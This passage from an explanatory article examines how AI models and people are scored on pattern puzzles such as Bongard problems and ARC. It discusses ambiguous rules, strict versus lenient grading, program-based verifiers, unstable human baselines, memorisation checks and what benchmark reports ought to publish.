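o1 therefore succeeded in all three tasks on only 14 of the 44 problems, mostly because of the sorting. In problem 96, where groups of lines form triangles or quadrangles, it stated the rule in all three attempts but sorted only half the pictures correctly.

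Requiring all twelve pictures to be right is demanding, because a solver that sorts each picture correctly 95% of the time, independently, will get all twelve right only 54% of the time. Some rules are also hard to apply to one picture at a time. In problem 2, the figures are large or small only relative to each other. o1 stated this rule every time but sorted only nine of the twelve pictures correctly, though GPT-4o sorted all twelve correctly.

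o1 may also have remembered some of the answers, since Bongard's problems and solutions have been public for decades. Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have been in the models' training data. Langenfeld and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in a similar sorting task by swapping the two sides. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, which suggests that it had not memorised which side each picture belonged to. But the researchers had already given the model the rule, so this result doesn't rule out that a model remembers the published solutions.

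### Why sorting does not remove the ambiguity

Suppose 4, 16 and 64 are on the left and 3, 7 and 15 are on the right. "Even numbers" and "square numbers" both separate the two sides. The solver now has to sort four new numbers between the two sides.

| New number | Side under "even numbers" | Side under "square numbers" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | Left | Left |
| 21 | Right | Right |
| 10 | Left | Right |
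| 9 | Right | Left |

If the key follows "square numbers", a solver who uses "even numbers" will get two of the four right, the same score that tossing a coin would give on average. The program marks every answer as instructed, but the total doesn't show that the solver found a rule that fits all the examples and applied it without a mistake.

The simplest remedy is to add an example that fits only one of the rules. If 10 appears on the right from the start, "even numbers" no longer fits. The designer can also base the score on numbers such as 36 and 21, where both rules give the same answer, and use 10 and 9 only to see which rule the solver followed. Both remedies require the designer to think of the rival rule first.

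Holding back some of a problem's pictures for the test can make the problem more ambiguous. For the classic problems, Małkiński and colleagues removed the sixth picture from each side and asked the models to sort those two. With ten pictures instead of twelve, the probability that a random yes/no feature separates the sides rises from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 512. A removed picture may also be one that Bongard included to exclude a particular rule. In problem 21, for example, only one left-hand picture lacks a large figure. A solver who has not seen it may reasonably conclude that a large figure is required, and then put that picture on the wrong side.

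### Producing an exact output

In ARC, the solver produces a whole grid, and a program compares it with the correct one. The answer earns credit only if the grid's size and the colour of every cell are correct. Guessing the answer by luck is almost impossible, because even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours per cell can be filled in a billion ways.

The program still checks only the output. In the ConceptARC study, more than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. A solver can also find the right rule but lose the point by getting one cell wrong.

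Scores on ARC have risen quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5% on the original benchmark and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Ambiguous puzzles matter more when a model fails only 2.5% of a test, because a few puzzles with a second defensible answer could account for many of the remaining failures.

Under the usual ARC rules, a solver can submit two grids for each test input and gets credit if either is correct. This helps when two rules are plausible, as long as the solver notices both. But the second attempt also gives the solver another chance after an ordinary mistake. If each attempt is independently right 60% of the time, the solver will score 84% with two. If the benchmark also reports first-attempt scores, readers can see how much the second attempt added, though not whether it resolved an ambiguity or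 corrected a mistake.

### Turning a stated rule into a program

A program can also check the rule itself, if someone can translate it into code that runs on the pictures. Langenfeld and colleagues, most of whom are at Cornell University, built a system that does this for Bongard problems:

1. A model looks at the pictures and proposes twelve rules. Before writing the first six, it sees the solutions to the three preceding problems. Before writing the other six, it sees the solutions to three random ones.
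2. The model translates a proposed rule into several short Python programs. Each program takes a picture and decides whether the rule is true of it.
3. The system adjusts the numbers in each program. For problem 11, where elongated shapes are on one side and compact ones on the other, a program can measure how close a shape is to a circle, but the model can't easily guess the cut-off. An optimiser has 15 steps to find the value that sorts the example pictures best.
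4. If a program still makes mistakes, the model gets one chance to revise it.
5. The system keeps the best programs if they sort at least 90% of the example pictures correctly, and they vote on the side for each picture held back for testing. If no program is good enough, the model judges those pictures itself, reasoning in words.
6. The system gives the highest-scoring rule as its answer.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the system solved 51 of 99 problems, while the model alone solved 44. With GPT-4o, the system solved 31 and the model alone solved 24. Programs were better than verbal reasoning at checking spatial rules, but worse at checking rules about counting or more abstract concepts.

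The gain may be due to chance. On problems 2 to 91, the system solved 12 that Claude had missed on its own and missed 6 that Claude had solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 24% of the time.

Some of the differences also came from the raters. In problem 49, Claude on its own answered that three small circles were inside the large shape on the left and outside it on the right, and one of the two raters rejected this. Both raters accepted the full system's similar rule, that three small circles were grouped closely together inside a larger shape. In half of the 12 problems that the full system was credited with solving and Claude on its own was not, one rater had accepted Claude's own rule.

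Even so, rater disagreement doesn't explain the overall difference. On the same 90 problems, the score was 45 to 39 when both raters had to accept a rule, and would have been 54 to 47 if one rater had been enough.

Programs can also test whether a solver can create new examples, a skill that sorting does not test. *RuleForge* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models write programs that draw scenes following a rule. However, a single scene can still satisfy two rules, just as 36 is both even and square.

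### Using such a program as a grader

The Cornell system's rule checker, which Langenfeld and colleagues call the verifier, looks useful for grading. It doesn't compare an answer with a reference solution, so it could accept a fitting rule that the puzzle's author never thought of. A person can also inspect its decision on each picture. But the published results show four problems with using it this way.

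First, even when given the correct rule, the Claude version sorted only 86.5% of the held-back pictures correctly. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every picture, it would sort all twelve pictures correctly for only about 18% of correct rules. The mistakes probably cluster on certain problems, so the figure should be higher, but a grader that required a perfect result would still reject many good answers.

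Relaxing the requirement makes it easier for an irrelevant rule to pass by chance. In the test where the verifier receives the correct rule, the verifier learns from five pictures on each side, and a program can qualify with one mistake. An irrelevant measurement with an adjustable cut-off separates ten pictures perfectly about once in 126 tries, but passes about once in 13 if one mistake is allowed. The held-back pictures give some protection, but a grader should not accept a rule because it nearly fits.

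The system can also give solvers too much credit. It writes several programs for each rule, adjusts their numbers and keeps the best one, although restating an answer as a test should not improve it. If a solver writes only that the shapes on the left are "irregular", the system may produce a measure of irregularity that happens to separate the pictures, and the solver would get credit for precision that the system added.

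A program can separate the pictures without expressing a reasonable rule. For example, a program that just lists the six pictures on the left is easy to write and will always pass.

The 48 problems that the system failed to solve are also hard to interpret. For each, at least one rater rejected the rule that the verifier had ranked highest. In problem 58, where the solid squares on one side are all the same size, the top-ranked rule was that the picture contains an even number of solid squares. The verifier made a mistake if that rule fails on any of the pictures, but if it fits them all, the raters rejected an alternative rule that also works. In other cases, the verifier had no good rule to choose. For problem 75, none of the twelve proposed rules expressed the right concept.

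The verifier is therefore better suited to helping human graders than to replacing them. It could flag the pictures that seem to break a rule, and a person could check them. Researchers would first need to test it on rules already known to be correct or incorrect, including some that fail on exactly one picture.

### Limiting the rules a solver may use

Designers can remove most of the ambiguity from number sequences by telling solvers which rules are allowed. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used eight families of functions, such as arithmetic and geometric progressions, and listed them in the models' instructions. Each family has two constants that can be any whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 197 possible functions.

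With so few functions, a program can find every valid continuation of a sequence. The dataset has 140 sequences with one valid continuation and 57 with more than one. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19, because 4x + 3 gives 7, 11, 15 and 19 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4. It can also continue with 15, because multiplying x by 3 and then changing the last two binary digits of the result to 1 gives 7, 11, 15 and 15 when x is 2, 3, 4 and 5.

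| x | 3x | In binary | Last two digits changed to 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

Few people would think of the second rule, but it belongs to one of the eight families, so the grader has to accept it. The chemist's continuation of the Fibonacci numbers would be wrong here because no function in the set counts the structural forms of molecules. Rejecting that continuation is fair because the solver knows in advance which functions are in the set.

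A program can still reject a correct rule if it requires an exact match. On the sequences with one continuation, Bartsch and colleagues accepted a function only if it exactly matched the one that had generated the sequence. GPT-4 gave the right next number 78.6% of the time and the right function 59.1% of the time. But different functions can produce the same numbers. The examples in the instructions include x to the power of 0 and 5 to the power of 0, which both always give 1. Running the two functions and comparing their outputs avoids this problem.

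The dataset also allows a check that needs no answer key. Bartsch and colleagues asked a model for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. A program then tested whether the rule produced the given numbers followed by the model's own continuation. A model can pass by answering 15 and giving the binary rule, or by answering 19 and giving 4x + 3. GPT-4 was consistent in 82% of cases, whereas choosing at random among the valid answers would have given about 15%.

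Models were worse at noticing that a sequence had several answers. When Bartsch and colleagues asked for every possible continuation, no model named more than 41% of them on average. These were 2023 models, and current ones would probably do better. But a second attempt helps with an ambiguous puzzle only if the solver sees the alternative answer, so designers who allow two attempts for this reason should separately measure how well models find alternatives.

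Limiting the rules makes grading reliable, but an ordinary program could then solve the puzzles by trying all 197 functions almost instantly. The test still measures how well a model searches a known set of functions and does the arithmetic, but no longer whether it can work out which features of the items matter, which is much of the difficulty of a Bongard problem.

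## Comparing models with people and interpreting the score

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that the test's designers say it measures. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to it. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the ability, as a driving test held entirely in an empty car park would. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the ability raises or lowers scores, as when a driving test gives instructions in a language the driver barely speaks.

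A pattern puzzle test that checks only which picture the solver picks doesn't test whether the solver can state the rule. A solver can lose points by misreading a picture or not knowing a word such as "convex", and can gain points by having seen the solution before.

Guessing what the author had in mind is harder to classify. Depeweg and colleagues, who treat a Bongard problem as an act of communication, consider it part of the task. They suspect that any visual task in which two people interact through language needs some of this reasoning. For instance, if a scene has only one circle, a speaker doesn't need to call it "the outline circle". On this view, a solver who finds a fitting rule but not Bongard's has missed something that matters. But if researchers present the test as a measure of finding patterns, a solver who shares Bongard's habits of description has an unfair advantage.

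### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

Strict scoring suits the first interpretation and lenient scoring the second, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose two models each answer 100 puzzles, and raters find all of their other fitting rules reasonable.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended rule | 60 | 50 |
| Another fitting rule | 5 | 22 |
| No acceptable rule | 35 | 28 |
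| Strict score | 60% | 50% |
| Lenient score | 65% | 72% |

Model A leads by 10 points under strict scoring, and model B leads by 7 under lenient scoring. Both rankings are valid because strict scoring measures how well a model finds the author's rule, while lenient scoring measures how well it finds any rule that works.

The lenient ranking also depends on the raters. If they accepted only 3 of model A's 5 unintended rules and 13 of model B's 22, the models would tie at 63. Slightly stricter raters would put model A ahead, and slightly more generous ones model B.

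These numbers are invented, but real scores can change by as much. In the ConceptARC study, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost exactly the same on text versions of the puzzles when only the intended rules counted. When any fitting rule counted, o3 was nearly 14 points ahead.

### Similar totals from different problems

Two solvers can also get similar totals by solving different problems. Wüst and colleagues gave Bongard's problems to 20 people online, who solved an average of 47%. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, solved 43%. The results differ much more when the problems are grouped by the kind of rule they need.

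| Type of rule | Number of problems | People | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial position | 41 | 46% | 17% |
| Abstract concept | 30 | 54% | 77% |
| Number | 15 | 36% | 42% |
| Same or different | 7 | 47% | 29% |
| Size | 6 | 53% | 67% |
| All | 99 | 47% | 43% |

There were 31 problems that more than half of the people solved and o1 did not, and 16 that o1 solved and most people did not. In problem 8, the figures are on the right in one group of pictures and on the left in the other. Eighteen of the 20 people solved it, but all eight models failed in all three attempts. Problem 4 separates convex figures from nonconvex ones. None of the 20 people solved it, while o1 succeeded in two of three attempts.

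Wüst and colleagues suggest that models benefit from broad knowledge and that some people may not know geometric concepts such as convexity. If so, problem 4 partly tests vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the term could still describe the figures as dented, and a fair grader should accept that. The published counts don't show whether people failed to notice the dents or gave descriptions that the grader rejected.

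The overall comparison therefore depends on how many problems of each type Bongard drew. With 30 spatial problems and 41 about abstract concepts, instead of the reverse, the same success rates would give o1 about 49% and people about 48%. A four-point lead that disappears when the mix changes is weak evidence about which solver is better at Bongard problems in general. The 29-point gap on spatial problems is more informative, at least about o1.

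### Two human baselines for the same problems

The figure for people can be even less stable than the figures for models. The online study and a laboratory study both gave people Bongard's problems 2 to 50. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2024) report the laboratory study in *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints*, the later journal version of their work on the rule-finding program. Wüst and colleagues compare the two sets of results.

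| | Laboratory study | Online study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Five university students who worked on every problem | 20 people recruited through Prolific |
| Average solved, out of 49 | 42 | 20 |
| Range | 40–45 | 7–31 |
| Skipping a problem | Only after two minutes | After 49 seconds on average |

A model that solved 35 of these problems would score far above the average online participant but below all five students. Researchers could call the same result superhuman or subhuman, depending on which study they cited.

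Chance doesn't explain a difference this large, since the two ranges don't overlap. Wüst and colleagues first point to recruitment. The laboratory participants were all university students, while people on Prolific have a wide range of education and experience. The online study required only that participants speak English as a first language.

Time probably matters too. The online study had three sessions of about 30 minutes with 33 problems each, which left less than a minute per problem. Participants could click "I don't know" and move on. They received bonuses for correct solutions, but Wüst and colleagues think they may have cared more about finishing quickly. In the laboratory, participants who were stuck had to keep looking for two minutes, and some problems become obvious only after a while.

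The researchers tried to remove people who made little effort. Of the 30 people they recruited, 23 finished. They then excluded two who had attempted too few problems and one who had submitted nonsense in the last session. These exclusions probably raised the online average. The laboratory average covers only participants who worked on all the problems, which may also have favoured persistent people.

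The online average of 20 also doesn't match the study's table of results for each problem, which shows that the 20 online participants produced 510 correct solutions to problems 2 to 50, or 25.5 each. The table's overall average of about 47 out of 99 matches the rest of the paper, so 25.5 is probably the better number. Even using 25.5, the students solved about 16 more problems per person.

Grading could be another cause, although Wüst and colleagues don't discuss it or say outright who graded all of the people's answers. Equally good answers could get different average scores if a strict judge graded one study and a generous person graded the other.

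Grading probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Even starting from 25.5, a more generous grader would have to accept an answer to 70% of the problems that the online participants had failed, including those they had skipped. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, permissive coding accepted a little over a fifth of the answers that strict coding had rejected. The same proportion here would add about five problems. Testing this would require the same raters to grade both sets of answers without knowing which study each came from.

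The right baseline depends on the purpose. The students' results are closer to what people can do when they try, while the online results are closer to what they do in a quick paid task. A claim that a model has matched human ability therefore needs evidence like the students' results. If participants can skip problems, researchers should also report how many they skipped, because a skipped problem shows only that the person stopped trying.

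### Grading people by hand and models by machine

Comparisons are also less reliable when different graders score people and models. Suppose people and a model each give good answers to 50 of 100 puzzles. Human raters accept 95% of the people's good answers, a model judge accepts 80% of the model's, and neither grader accepts any bad answers. People would score 47.5% and the model 40%, even though they did equally well.

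Małkiński and colleagues also had human raters grade people's answers and models grade the models' answers. The 30 participants solved between 23 and 59 of the 60 photograph problems, averaging 39.2. No model solved more than 13.

The gap here is too wide for grading errors to explain. Even if the judges had missed a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good answers, its true score would have been about 20. All eight models together, using every prompting method, solved 22 or 23 problems (the paper gives both counts). The weakest participant alone did at least as well.

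The conclusion is less secure when the scores are close. Langenfeld and colleagues report that the Claude version of their system solved 51 problems, more than the human average of 47. They took the human figure from Wüst and colleagues and graded only their own models' answers. Because both of their raters had to accept a rule, the comparison may be unfair to the system.

Another difference favours the system. It made half of its proposals after seeing the solutions to the three preceding problems. These solutions could have been hints, because Bongard arranged the problems so that earlier ones introduce ideas used in later ones. The online study doesn't mention giving people this help.

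The choice of human baseline matters more than any of this. The average student in the laboratory study solved 42 of problems 2 to 50, and would need to solve only nine of the remaining 50 to reach 51. Even in the online study, the five best participants averaged about 63, and the best one solved 68. Beating the average of one group of online participants doesn't show that the system is better than people in general.

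Using the same graders for models and people would avoid part of the problem, and it need not take much extra work. People's answers are also short texts, so the model judges that graded over 20,000 model answers for Małkiński and colleagues could have graded the 1,800 from people. Human raters could then check a mixed sample of both without knowing the source. If people's average changed a lot under the model judges, readers would know not to trust a small gap between models and people.

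### Which correct answer a solver chooses

The comparisons so far measure how often solvers succeed. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) instead examines which correct answer a solver chooses when there are several.

The three Stanford researchers wrote 270 puzzles, each with 3 to 8 correct solutions that can be listed in full. The puzzles belong to five families:

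- In the arithmetic puzzles, the solver makes 24 from four numbers.
- In the mazes, the solver finds one of the shortest paths.
- In the rook puzzles, the solver places tokens on a small board so that no two share a row or column.
- In the Minesweeper puzzles, the solver names one hidden cell that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine.
- In the Sudoku puzzles, the solver finds one empty cell where a given digit is allowed.

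The researchers kept data from 521 people in the United States and tested three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main comparison used 100 of the puzzles and 104 of the people. Each person attempted all 100 puzzles, and each model answered every puzzle 100 times. Experiments on how presentation affects the answer used the other 170 puzzles and 417 people.

Answers that differ only trivially count as the same solution. In the arithmetic puzzles, for example, changing the order of the numbers in a sum does not make a new solution. The researchers then discarded all wrong answers and measured how evenly the correct ones were spread. Their measure is normalised entropy:

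normalised entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ k

Here k is the number of correct solutions, and pⱼ is the share of correct answers that gave solution j. The numerator is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is, and the denominator is the highest entropy possible with k solutions. The score is 0 if every correct answer is the same and 1 if all the solutions are equally common. The next table shows invented examples for a puzzle with four solutions.

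| Share of answers giving each solution | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 |
| 55%, 25%, 10%, 10% | 0.82 |
| 90%, 5%, 5%, 0% | 0.28 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues found that people averaged 0.82, while the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.48. People had the highest average in every family.

| Puzzle family | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
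| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

On Sudoku, GPT chose the same cell almost every time, while people spread their choices nearly evenly. The models' choices were also generally more like one another's than like people's.

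Accuracy alone shows none of this. People solved 90.5% of the main puzzles, and at least 98% of the models' answers across the whole study were valid. From those figures, a reader would conclude only that the puzzles were easy and that the models made fewer mistakes than people.

These differences would affect the score if the answer key were incomplete. If the key listed only one solution, written by a person chosen at random from the group in the second row of the invented examples, people in that group would match it about 39% of the time. A model that gives one solution 90% of the time, as in the third row, would match it about 51% of the time if that solution was also people's most common answer, but only about 26% of the time if it was their second most common. Every answer is correct, so these differences come entirely from the key.

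How a puzzle is presented could also affect such a score. In one experiment, the researchers outlined the cells for about half of the correct answers and an equal number of wrong ones. In another, they showed mirror images of the same board. Both changes strongly affected which answers the models chose, although neither affected which answers were correct. People were less influenced than the models by the outlines, but more influenced by a related puzzle they had just solved.

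People and models also had difficulty with different kinds of puzzles. The researchers estimated difficulty from response time for people and from the amount of reasoning text for models. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for models but easier than average for people. Within a family, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. As with the Bongard problems, whether people or models appear to do better can depend on the mix of puzzles.

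The entropy results compare 104 different people with one model answering 100 times. They show that a group of people gives more varied answers than repeated runs of one model, but not that each person is more varied than a model, since a single person might also choose the same kind of Sudoku cell every time. This is still the relevant comparison for anyone thinking of replacing a group of people with many copies of one model.

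People also had up to four tries at each puzzle and learned when an answer was wrong, while models had one try. Some of the people's final answers were therefore not their first, which may have added variety. The main results come from the models' low reasoning setting. Raising it to medium, or asking the models to answer as a human participant would, did not consistently make the answers more varied or more like people's.

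The study doesn't show whether the same is true of rules stated in words. The solutions in the study can be listed, so a program can count them. To repeat the analysis with Bongard problems, researchers would first have to decide which answers express the same rule, and the entropy would depend on those decisions. For example, if a grader treated every rewording as a new rule, any solver's answers would look varied.

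### Published solutions in the training data

A model may also score well because it has seen the answers. Strict scoring gives full credit for a memorised reference solution but none for a different rule that the model works out for itself. A model that can find the intended rule for 40 of 100 puzzles, and has memorised a random fifth of the solutions, would score about 52 instead of 40. Lenient scoring doesn't remove those extra points, but it does give credit to a model that worked out a different rule.

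The risk is high for Bongard's problems, because a public website lists the solutions. Wüst and colleagues took their reference solutions from that site, so a model that had memorised the page would repeat the same text the judge used to grade it.

There is some evidence that the 2024 models had not simply memorised the list. The published solution to problem 8 is simply right versus left, yet the eight models failed all 24 attempts at it. When the researchers gave them the two concepts and asked about one picture at a time, seven of the eight sorted every picture correctly. These seven could identify the figures' positions, but they had neither worked out that position mattered nor recalled it from the published solution. The models may still have memorised other solutions, and those solutions have had more chances to enter the training data of newer models.

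Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by swapping the sides in a sorting task, the inversion check mentioned earlier. The swap changed GPT-4o's accuracy about as little as it changed Claude's.

| Model | Original sides | Swapped sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 83.8% |

Neither model seems to have relied on remembering which side each picture was on, but both already had the rule and so did not need to recall it. Each picture kept its concept when it changed sides, so a model that remembered which concept went with which picture would also pass.

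The researchers conclude only that memorisation does not "fully explain" the models' performance. That conclusion is reasonable for sorting, but Claude may still have relied on memory for some of the 44 problems it solved on its own.

Swapping the sides in the rule-stating task would partly help. A model that recited "large figures, small figures" in the published order would get the sides backwards, but a model could still remember the two concepts and look at the pictures to see which belonged where.

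A better test for recitation is to change the puzzle so that the published solution is wrong. A designer could redraw problem 2 with large and small figures on both sides and a new rule about their shape. A model that still answered "large and small" would probably be reciting. Fascendini and colleagues altered riddles in this way, and models did much worse on them than on the originals. Such a drop can have other causes, including a tendency to answer as if there were a trick, so researchers need to read the wrong answers as well as count them.

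Researchers can also use entirely new puzzles, but this changes the difficulty too. Małkiński and colleagues expressed Bongard's concepts in photographs, so that the old pictures could not help a model remember the solution. When given the whole problem at once, GPT-4o solved 17 of the 100 originals but only 5 of the 60 photograph problems. It may have remembered some of the originals, or the photographs may only have been harder for it to interpret. People in that study solved 65% of the photograph problems, while other people in the online study solved 47% of the originals. The photographs were therefore probably not much harder for people, but they could still be harder for a model.

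### What to publish with a score

A single percentage doesn't give readers enough information to tell these explanations apart. A report on a benchmark of open-ended pattern puzzles should include:

1. The strict and lenient scores for every model, with the number of intended rules, other acceptable rules, unacceptable fitting rules, rules that fail and unclear answers.
2. The judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each model, and the number of answers that people checked. If people took the test, the report should give the same figures for their answers.
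3. The raters' agreement before discussion, separately for whether a rule fits and whether it is reasonable, with the four counts behind each kappa.
4. The list of accepted answers, with the reason for accepting each one and the version of the list used for the score.
5. The disputed answers in the solver's own words, with each rater's verdict and reason.
6. The conditions for human participants: who they were, how long they had, when they could skip, what they earned and who graded them.
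7. The date when each puzzle and its solution became public, and the results of any checks for memorisation.

Researchers should also publish the results for each puzzle. Readers can see the conflict between 20 and 25.5 in the online study only because Wüst and colleagues printed how many people solved each problem. Depeweg and colleagues went further and published the rules their program had found for all 39 problems, because they expected some readers to disagree about which ones it had solved.

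The main claim should name the ability and the comparison group. For the invented models above, the counts support "model A found the author's rule more often, and model B found an acceptable rule more often," but not the broader claim that "model A is better at reasoning." If a model beats 20 people who could skip any problem, the claim should include both the number of people and their option to skip.
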